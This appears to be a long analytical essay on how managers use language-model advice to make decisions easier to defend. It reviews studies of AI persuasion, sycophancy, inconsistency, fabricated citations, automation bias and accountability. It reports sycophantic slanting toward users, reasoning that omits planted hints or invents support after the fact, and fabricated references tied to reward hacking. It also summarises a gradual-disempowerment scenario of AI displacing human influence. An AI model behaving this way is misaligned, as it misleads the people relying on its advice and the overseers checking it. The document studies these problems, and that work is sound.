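A manager who relies on a credit score can show only a number, so to defend a decision she has to point to the score's track record or the authority behind it. A language model gives her an argument about the particular case, which she can paste into a memo. It provides the kind of "narrative" that pension funds may value in their consultants, at almost no cost.

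These arguments can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Compared with a chat about something else, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and AI moved it by 12.9. In the last experiment, which involved real money, AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence in the pound and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

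AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. AI replied with 294 words on average in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to their sense that the other party had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

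A superior is harder to persuade than these participants, who were discussing policies they had no responsibility for. She may know the subject, and she can ask her staff to check the claims. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. Critics often start asking about a decision after that long, and the memo then has to convince them again.

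### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The reasons a model gives may have little to do with how it reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this on 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that the user favored a particular option. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. A cruder keyword count found such mentions in about 87.5% of the preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are what a manager will normally forward. The exact rates are uncertain, because different ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

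In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model toward a wrong answer, it sometimes invented support for that answer in its reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that models can keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

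Asking for reasons can also change the advice. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), between a fifth and more than a third of models' choices about affordable housing changed when researchers asked for a rationale first. The change may be an improvement. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices between gambles closer to those of a rational economic agent, though asking for a long mathematical explanation often undid part of the gain.

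Unreliable explanations do less harm to defensibility than one might expect. A board can judge an argument on its merits, whatever produced it, and human advisers also think of reasons after making up their minds. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) grants that a plausible rationale is useful for communicating a possible reason, but denies that it is evidence of how a decision was made. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that American judges who review government agencies lack the expertise to redo the agencies' work, so they check for records, reasons and procedures, and often ask whether a decision was plausible rather than correct. During a technical case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

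The difference between a plausible explanation and a true one matters when someone asks for the real cause of a decision. Suppose an AI system ranks job applicants and explains a low ranking by poor communication skills. A rejected applicant's lawyer resubmits the same application under a different name, and the ranking rises. The employer now has to answer a discrimination claim with an explanation that sounded plausible but evidently wasn't the real reason.

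### Reasons for a conclusion already chosen

The AI systems in the persuasion experiments argued for whichever position the researchers assigned them. A manager who has made up her mind can likewise ask for the best case for her decision, and will probably get a good one. The risk is greater if models are sycophantic, meaning they slant their advice toward the user's opinion without being asked. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found that when a user merely stated a wrong answer, the model's reasoning shifted toward that answer in 31% of cases for the most resistant model and 79% for the most susceptible. Of the four models Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested, some challenged a manager's flawed instructions and others went along with them.

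Sycophantic advice can still improve decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in tasks such as investing, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings on average, bringing opposing sides closer by 0.22 standard deviations. Answers also became more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. Even a chatbot told to be more sycophantic did not leave people further apart than no chat did. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the opposite.

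This is good evidence against the fear that AI only repeats people's own views back to them. But the participants wanted to choose well and had no superior to convince. A manager who wants protection can put the eight supporting arguments in her memo and leave out the other five. The chatbot has given her a fair warning, but nobody else will see it unless they read the conversation.

### The same answer twice

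Mason City's officials relied on ChatGPT's answer about *Friday Night Lights*, but it gave a reporter the opposite answer. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's advice changes when only the wording of the question changes. They wrote 240 high-stakes scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and described the same odds in two ways, such as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. The seven models they tested could recommend yes or no, or express uncertainty.

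The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, from 22% for the most consistent model to 63% for the least. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and the most common was from "uncertain" to "no" when the question mentioned failure. Only 0.63% switched between "yes" and "no". In a further test, rewriting the probabilities in a standard form cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, so an organization could remove much of the problem by controlling how staff phrase their questions.

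An AI system can give different advice when asked the same question. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) submitted the same prompt five times and got somewhat different financial recommendations, although the broad pattern stayed the same. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examined the effect of a client answering a question about risk differently on different days. Having the model ask a follow-up question made its advice more cautious but not detectably more consistent.

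When a model is asked the same question repeatedly, its reasons seem to vary more than its factual answers. In a small test for *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a model answered the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. The similarity between its answers, where 1 means identical, was 0.92 for factual questions and 0.55 for questions that asked for a justification. Part of the difference may come from phrasing, since a justification can be worded in more ways than a publication date. Models are much steadier when they apply fixed criteria. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three leading models marked the same Thai bar exam answers three times, and agreement between each model's own marks ranged from 0.88 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect.

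If an AI system answers inconsistently, critics who repeat a manager's question may get a different answer, which makes her decision harder to defend. But inconsistency also lets a manager who wants a particular recommendation reword her question until she gets it. If each wording independently has a 30% chance of producing that recommendation, she has an 83% chance of getting it at least once in five attempts.

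A model can also be too consistent. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, put seven common business dilemmas to several models. The models mostly favored the fashionable side, such as making a product distinctive over selling a standard one cheaply, and using AI to assist workers over replacing them. According to Levina's summary, they did so almost uniformly across thousands of simulations, whatever the company's circumstances. Advice to be distinctive is poor for a discount grocer whose strength is low prices. But it is easy to defend, because the board has heard the same from other companies, and a manager whose fashionable strategy fails will not be the only one.

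### A record that someone can check

A chat automatically records the question, the answer and the time, but accountability requires more than this record. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for the accountable use of language models, calls for a named professional who remains responsible, output that people can trace to its sources, and a way for those affected to contest the result. The organization has to provide the professional and the way to contest results, because the model cannot.

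An inspector may also need to know which system gave the advice and how well it worked at the time. Suppliers update and withdraw their models, so asking the same question a year later may reveal little about the original answer. Caputo proposes that American government agencies keep a file on every AI system they use, covering its purpose, test results, later monitoring and version changes. If an update effectively changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new public procedure. Most managers who consult a chatbot keep no such file.

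A full record of a manager's exchanges with an AI system can harm the manager it was supposed to protect. It would show, for example, the five ways she worded her question and the warnings she left out of her memo. Someone who wants protection from blame may therefore prefer to keep only the final answer, the kind of record that auditors have most reason to distrust.

Many professionals seem to feel unsafe relying on AI. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) analyzed how people explain their use of AI at work. They gave reasons related to accountability, such as responsibility, liability or trust, in 93.7% of the accounts in which they avoided AI, compared with 20.6% of those in which they used it to produce work. The first figure may be high partly because people who decline a time-saving tool in a workplace that prizes efficiency need an acceptable reason, such as responsibility.

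### Errors that embarrass

Some errors damage a manager's reputation much more than they damage the decision. A reference to a nonexistent document may not affect the conclusion, but it shows readers that nobody checked. Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund after delivering a report with errors of this kind.

Newer models invent fewer sources but still invent some. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. It also gives a range of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases before answering, but the original study counted wrong answers and misused sources as well as invented ones. The paper suggests that training may be partly to blame, because developers reward models for answers that look well supported, and an invented reference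 looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who does not check it.

Even specialists miss invented references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. The share with invented references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, although other researchers had reviewed the papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes that invented references often combine real authors with fictitious titles, and that models are more likely to invent them on unfamiliar subjects. Managers are least able to spot them on such subjects, but a specialist on the other side of a dispute may do so at once.

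A low error rate is not enough when even one error is unacceptable. If a model invents 1 reference in 100, a report with 20 references has about an 18% chance of containing at least one fake. Checking that each source exists takes a few minutes, and software can do much of it, so a careful office can meet this requirement even when the model alone does not. Checking whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for takes longer.

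### Audits, certificates and familiar names

AI systems, like credit scores, have the advantage that a manager's peers already use them. Conlon and Schwardmann put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million by February 2026, so few superiors will think it eccentric to consult one. Caputo notes that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". A White House memorandum had told agencies to speed up adoption. An official who uses AI on instructions is better protected from blame than one who uses it on her own initiative, as with the immigration officers who followed their agency's software.

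A well-known supplier adds reassurance too. People in the computer business used to say that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. But the supplier's name is weak evidence that a system suits a particular decision, and the terms of service for general chatbots typically make the user responsible for checking the output.

Certificates usually cover an organization's procedures. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, such as assessing risks, assigning responsibilities and reviewing results. A certificate shows that an outside body has examined these arrangements, not that any particular answer is correct. Standards can also have legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to officially recognized standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. This gives the developer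 a defense, and a manager who buys the system can at least say that she chose one that met the standard.

An audit can come closer to testing accuracy. Caputo wants courts to defer to agencies that have tested their AI systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, a rule he calls "deference to audit". One evaluation could support many decisions, so oversight would not become more expensive with each case. If auditors measured results on realistic cases, a system would have to be reasonably accurate to be defensible. But an audit is only as good as the information the auditor sees, as the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt showed. An average score can also hide the family-law questions that a system answers badly.

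For most decisions that managers now take to a chatbot, nobody has carried out such an audit. Managers can point only to the chatbot's familiar name and its many other users, which makes them look normal but would not satisfy a court that asked how reliable the system was.

### Which bar is higher

It is hard to show that an adviser is accurate when results arrive late. Suppose a company wants to compare two advisers on major strategic decisions, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. It would need about 390 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. A board that took five such decisions a year to one adviser would need 78 years. It could test AI on past decisions instead, but the model may have read how they turned out. In practice a board judges an adviser by its arguments and reputation, and language models argue well. The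 accuracy of human advisers is also hard to prove, so the lack of proof does not show that AI is worse.

The table compares the two bars for several kinds of decision. The verdicts are rough judgments.

| Decision | When the results show | What a critic can check | Higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business strategy or reorganization | Years later, with many other causes | Whether the reasons sound sensible and match what peers do | Accuracy |
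| Monthly sales forecast | Within weeks | The size of the errors | About equal |
| Court filing or official report | Soon after publication | Every source | Defensibility |
| Refusing a loan | Never, for people the lender turned down | Whether the stated reasons are specific and true | Defensibility |

Good arguments for a monthly forecast protect a manager only briefly, because the sales figures soon show whether she was right. When the decision is about strategy, current AI systems can give advice that is defensible enough without anyone knowing whether it is accurate enough. Their main shortcomings, such as inconsistent answers and explanations that don't reflect how they reached those answers, stay hidden unless someone repeats the question or reads the full conversation.

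Lending shows how an accurate system can be hard to defend. American lenders have to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision, and *LAAF* cites guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US credit regulator, as the basis on which a customer can contest a decision. Suppose a new model would cut a lender's defaults from 5% to 4%, but combines thousands of signals that nobody can put into words. The lender may have good reason to keep its older, less accurate score because its staff can explain it. It could ask a language model to write an explanation for each refusal, and most applicants would probably accept it. But the explanation would only be a plausible guess at what the first model had done, and the lender would be in trouble if a customer proved it wrong.

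## What limits the spread of defensible but inferior advice

If many managers rely on AI advice that is easy to defend but hard to check, people could hand over a large share of decisions before AI judgment is better than theirs.

### From one manager's cover to a wide handover

The argument that this could happen has four steps.

1. A manager follows the AI because an error made with it brings her less blame.
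2. Her peers do the same, partly because it is safer to fail in company than alone.
3. Once most of them use the AI, anyone who decides without it has to explain why.
4. People lose skills they no longer practice, and organizations stop paying for independent checks, so nobody can show that the AI's advice is worse.

An invented example shows how far delegation could spread. Suppose managers' accuracy is spread evenly from 70% to 90%, and an AI system is right 75% of the time. At first, managers are blamed equally for errors whether or not they follow the AI, so only the least accurate quarter delegate, and average accuracy rises from 80% to 80.6%. Now suppose the blame for an error made with the AI falls by 6% of its original level for every 10% of managers who delegate. With a quarter delegating, the blame is 15% lower, and the AI becomes the safer choice for managers who are less than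 78.75% accurate. The share who delegate then rises to 44%, which lowers the blame again, and this continues until everyone delegates and average accuracy is 75%. If the blame falls by only 3% for every 10% who delegate, delegation stops at 40% of managers, and average accuracy is 80.4%, still slightly better than without the AI.

The result therefore depends on how quickly blame decreases as more people use the machine. The experiments on blame did not test this, because they did not vary how many other people relied on it. History gives some support for the idea that a tool becomes easier to defend once it is widely used. Lenders across the industry came to use a credit score of 620 as a cutoff, and banks kept using a pricing model that their own experts distrusted, because anyone who used a different one had to justify the choice.

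The evidence that skills and checks decline is mixed. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) cites research in which outside aids improved people's immediate performance but changed how they remembered and reasoned. It raises the possibility that an aid improves people's decisions now but weakens their ability to decide on their own. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher's article in Tech Policy Press, reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* warns that a fluent recommendation, especially from a language model, makes people less likely to work out an alternative.

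Experts seem less likely to rely too heavily on automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found such over-reliance and four that did not, all of which used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check the advice. Managers normally have an incentive to check, but it is weaker if they expect little blame for following the AI.

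### What *Gradual Disempowerment* adds and leaves out

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger handover in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. They think these institutions serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over those roles, they argue, institutions will have less reason to keep people well off, and voting and consumer choice will count for less. They think the loss could become irreversible and might lead to human extinction.

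They give several reasons why organizations would delegate. Companies will compete with rivals whose AI systems eventually make "better and faster decisions". AI is easier to copy than human expertise, and it isn't subject to many of the rules and taxes that apply to employees. Firms that expect to automate a task also stop training people to do it, so skills would decline even before the AI was ready. Governments will want to keep up with rival states, administer more cheaply and consistently, and have systems that don't challenge authority as human officials sometimes do.

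Kulveit and colleagues do not include personal blame among their reasons for delegation. They explain delegation mainly by what an organization gains from it, and they expect organizations that hold back to lose out. The argument that people delegate to avoid blame instead explains it by what the decision-maker gains, even if the organization loses. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Delegating to avoid blame does not require that progress, because people could do it with a system that never improved.

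Kulveit and colleagues attribute today's incentives to the "perceived value" of AI, which may be higher than its real value. They note that people already use AI for stories, pictures and analysis, which the best humans still do better, because it is cheap and can personalize its output. If organizations delegate early because AI's advice is easier to defend, humans could begin to lose influence sooner than expected from comparing human and AI abilities. But relying on AI for budgets or staffing is far from human disempowerment, and organizations may stop if the results are poor.

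### How competition punishes bad advice

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies to delegate to AI because they expect it to decide better. If its advice is worse, competition should discourage delegation, because a company that follows the advice will earn less than its rivals.

How quickly competition limits inferior advice depends on the decision. An online retailer that lets a poor system set thousands of prices a day may see its margins fall within weeks. Poor strategic advice can take years to do noticeable harm. Suppose one firm earns 10% a year on its capital and another, with a worse adviser, earns 9%. If both reinvest everything, the second is only about 9% smaller after ten years, and the managers who chose the adviser may have left by then.

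Competition also puts pressure only on companies that do worse than their rivals. If all the companies in a market ask similar models and get the same fashionable advice, none falls behind for taking it. And because companies compete on profit, one that uses a less accurate adviser may do better if the adviser saves enough staff time.

Public bodies seldom face competition. For example, people cannot take a benefit claim to a rival welfare department. Courts, elections and journalists correct some bad decisions, but slowly, as Robodebt showed.

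### Forecasts that remove excuses

Even without competition, a principal who sees how decisions turn out can stop trusting a bad adviser. The economist Robin Hanson argues that organizations often avoid learning this. He has promoted prediction markets inside companies, where employees trade contracts that pay out if, for example, a project finishes on time, and the contract's price serves as a forecast. In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Hanson wrote that the firms he approached usually accepted that these forecasts were cheap and more accurate than their own, but weren't interested.

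His explanation is that accurate forecasts take away excuses. When a project fails, its manager likes to say that nobody could have foreseen the failure. *Heads In The Sand*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that this excuse works badly if a public record shows that others did foresee it. If colleagues had put the chance of finishing on time at 20%, the manager would have to explain why she went ahead without changing the plan. In a summary of his essay, Hanson also suggests that people often make predictions to signal authority rather than to know the future.

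There is good evidence that prediction markets inside companies can improve forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) found that markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries reduced the mean squared error of expert forecasts by up to 25%, and noted that businesses had been slow to use them. But a 25% cut in squared error is only about a 13% cut in the typical error, so a forecast that was off by 10% would now be off by 8.7%. A firm could reasonably decide this was not worth the trouble. Samotsvety's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), a review by a group of forecasters, adds that even an accurate market normally has negligible value if it does not change decisions.

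Companies readily buy software that forecasts sales and supplies, so they do not avoid accuracy everywhere. Hanson could answer that a sales forecast seldom embarrasses the person who bought it, whereas a prediction market on her own project might. Blog readers have suggested two reasons why firms with better forecasts don't drive out the rest. One, commenting on Econlib (2011), replied that if accurate forecasts threaten all human managers, all firms will avoid them. Another, on Overcoming Bias, mentioned barriers to entry. These are only arguments, and the slow adoption of prediction markets could be explained equally well by their being a nuisance to run.

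If Hanson is right, companies will welcome AI arguments before they welcome AI forecasts that someone will score. The same model could write a memo giving eight reasons for a reorganization and estimate that the reorganization has a 30% chance of meeting its targets. If it failed, the manager would still have an excuse if only the memo existed, but not if the estimate were on record.

Custom could also favor scoring. Overcoming Bias' *Fail Faster* observes that when few firms use prediction markets, a manager who proposes one implies that people on her project are not telling the truth. If most firms used them, refusing one would make her look as if she had something to hide. Once checking advisers is customary, the need to explain departures from custom, which can protect a bad adviser, could lead managers to keep checking.

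Information about accuracy may also change who relies on a machine because its advice is easier to defend. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked people to estimate the value of a house they imagined owning. Some were deciding whether to sell it, and others were reporting its value on a loan application. Each then received an estimate from an algorithm or a human real estate agent and could revise their own.

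When participants did not know how accurate the adviser was, they relied on the algorithm more for the loan application than for the decision to sell. Telling them that the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate made them rely more on the human in both settings, but it did less to increase reliance on the algorithm when they had to report to a lender. In a follow-up experiment on reporting, people whose goal was objectivity preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly than people whose goal was accuracy did. This is fairly direct evidence that people use algorithms to look impartial, though the house and the lender were imaginary.

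### Why decision-makers resist disclosure

Organizations that know how often their systems fail may not want to disclose it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats public agencies, and private firms that decide on jobs, homes, education or credit, as agents of the public. Disclosure can expose these organizations to lawsuits, embarrassment and competition and leave them less freedom to decide, while most of the benefit goes to others.

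Agents therefore resist disclosure, but they seldom give these reasons. They may say instead that unqualified applicants would use the information to get decisions they don't deserve, or that rivals would copy their trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both problems can be real, but want regulators to stop taking such claims at face value. They add that a system too complex to understand gives "cover" for withholding facts that anyone could understand, such as its objectives and the data that went into it. An organization may even choose such a system when a transparent one would work nearly as well.

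The designer of a system faces the same incentives. Like a bail judge, she may work hardest to prevent the errors that people will notice and blame on her, and neglect those that stay hidden. Automation moves this discretion to whoever designs or buys the system. Amazon once developed a tool to screen job applicants and trained it on its past hiring, which had favored men. The tool reproduced the bias, so one design decision replaced many biased hiring decisions.

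Cofone and Strandburg propose that organizations publish an error profile, which shows how often a system makes each type of mistake for each group of people. A system with an overall error rate of 10% could have a rate of 3% for one group and 35% for another. An error profile reveals little about how the system works, so the risk of people gaming the system or of exposing trade secrets is not a good reason to withhold it. If the pattern looked suspicious, the organization would have to justify it or disclose more.

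This would expose some defensible but inferior advisers if someone knew the right answers. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating them by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly. That could work for loan applications or benefit claims, but a company has no sample of mergers to review. Their proposal is also an untested legal argument, and organizations that benefit from secrecy will presumably oppose it.

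### Making someone answer for following the advice

Principals can also change what a manager has to answer for. Much of the evidence on whether this helps comes from aviation research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. People may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow its wrong instruction despite having better information. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

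Other experiments are less clear about whether accountability helps. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that students and pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But in a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. Telling people they are accountable may not make them feel accountable, and those who do feel accountable may simply be more careful people. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but only when they were not accountable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that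 automation bias persists with newer AI, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

One common design makes a named person responsible for each decision. This could counter people's tendency to feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine, which *Check the box!* describes in a study of hiring. But this design can fail. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe a hypothetical therapist who supervises several chatbots and takes over only when one produces an output from a list of warning signs. She is responsible for harm that she has little chance to prevent. By Davies's law, the named person needs the time and authority to change the decision, and someone else should answer for choosing the system.

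A second design makes managers record their reasons whether they override the system or follow it, since a rule that covers only overrides discourages disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort. Suppose a manager gets 1 unit of blame for an error whether or not she followed the AI, and she dislikes writing a justification as much as 0.1 units of blame. If only overrides need a justification, she will follow the AI whenever she thinks it at least 45% likely to be right. If she has to write one either way, the effort no longer affects her choice, and her threshold returns to 50%.

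Requiring managers to give reasons for following the AI's advice, as well as for overriding it, does not ensure that the reasons are good, because a manager can ask the AI to write them. *Do the Right Thing*, the study of advertising staff, also found that accountability made people more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate. Asking for the manager's own view first may help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, except where checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and strategy memos are seldom easy to check.

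Principals also have to choose between reviewing the process and the results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues compared these in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), a ten-month study of 1,850 people who forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. They randomly assigned people to answer for their accuracy, for the quality of their reasoning and method, or for both equally. They then averaged each group's forecasts and scored them on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible).

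The group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, the group judged on both scored 0.30, and the group judged on process scored 0.33. On a yes-or-no question, these scores roughly correspond to giving the true outcome a 63%, 61% and 59% chance. The gap between the accuracy and process groups grew over time. But people judged on process wrote explanations that helped other forecasters more.

Judging both process and results therefore looks like a good compromise, but these forecasters got accuracy scores about three times a month. A company could get more frequent feedback by breaking a large decision into predictions that come due sooner. If an AI system recommends opening offices in another country, the manager could record the expected costs, number of customers and hiring dates for the first year, and the board could score those predictions. Bad scores would give the board an early warning, although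 good scores would not prove that the expansion was wise. The board would still need to look for errors that leave no visible result, such as good projects that the AI advised against.

### When the aid is better than the person

All these checks can lead to worse decisions if the AI is better than the manager. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which students flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to flag 6 and gave a wrong instruction in 6. Students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments could not. On average, they still followed 3.9 of the 6 wrong instructions and missed 2.4 of the 6 unflagged events, while students without the aid missed 0.2 of those 6 events.

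Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid caused about 6 errors per student but prevented about 11. Yet the students underestimated its reliability. They thought it notified them of about 81% of events, when it actually notified them of 94%.

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports that a person with an aid generally performs between the level of the person alone and that of the aid alone, partly because some people trust a superior aid too little. If such a person follows the aid to avoid blame, performance moves closer to what the aid can achieve. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied would have done better if they had overridden their aid less often. In the invented example, the first quarter of managers to delegate raised average accuracy, and protection from blame would have helped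 if it had reached only people like them.

Accountability can discourage useful delegation to AI. In Almog's study, image workers became less accurate when an evaluator could see how much they relied on AI. People working with a system far better than they are may override it too often, and outsiders may blame them for a bad outcome even when they were right to trust the system. A company that demands a justification every time someone follows an excellent system will cause more needless overrides.

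The case for letting cover speed up adoption is stronger if AI keeps improving. Suppose all the managers in the invented example delegate while the AI is right 75% of the time, and it later improves to 85%. Compared with deciding for themselves, they are right 5 percentage points less often at first and 5 points more often afterward. A few years of worse decisions may be worth accepting for many years of better ones. But the AI gives managers the same cover whether or not it improves, so they would have no more reason to notice if it stayed at 75%.

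An organization can keep testing whether AI decides better than its staff by having people decide a random sample of cases without it. Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 claims a year, has its staff decide 500 of them without AI, and later checks those decisions. If the AI is right 85% of the time and the staff 80%, the sample leads to about 25 additional errors a year. The insurer learns its staff's accuracy to within about 4 percentage points, and the staff stay in practice. A board makes too few large decisions for this to work.
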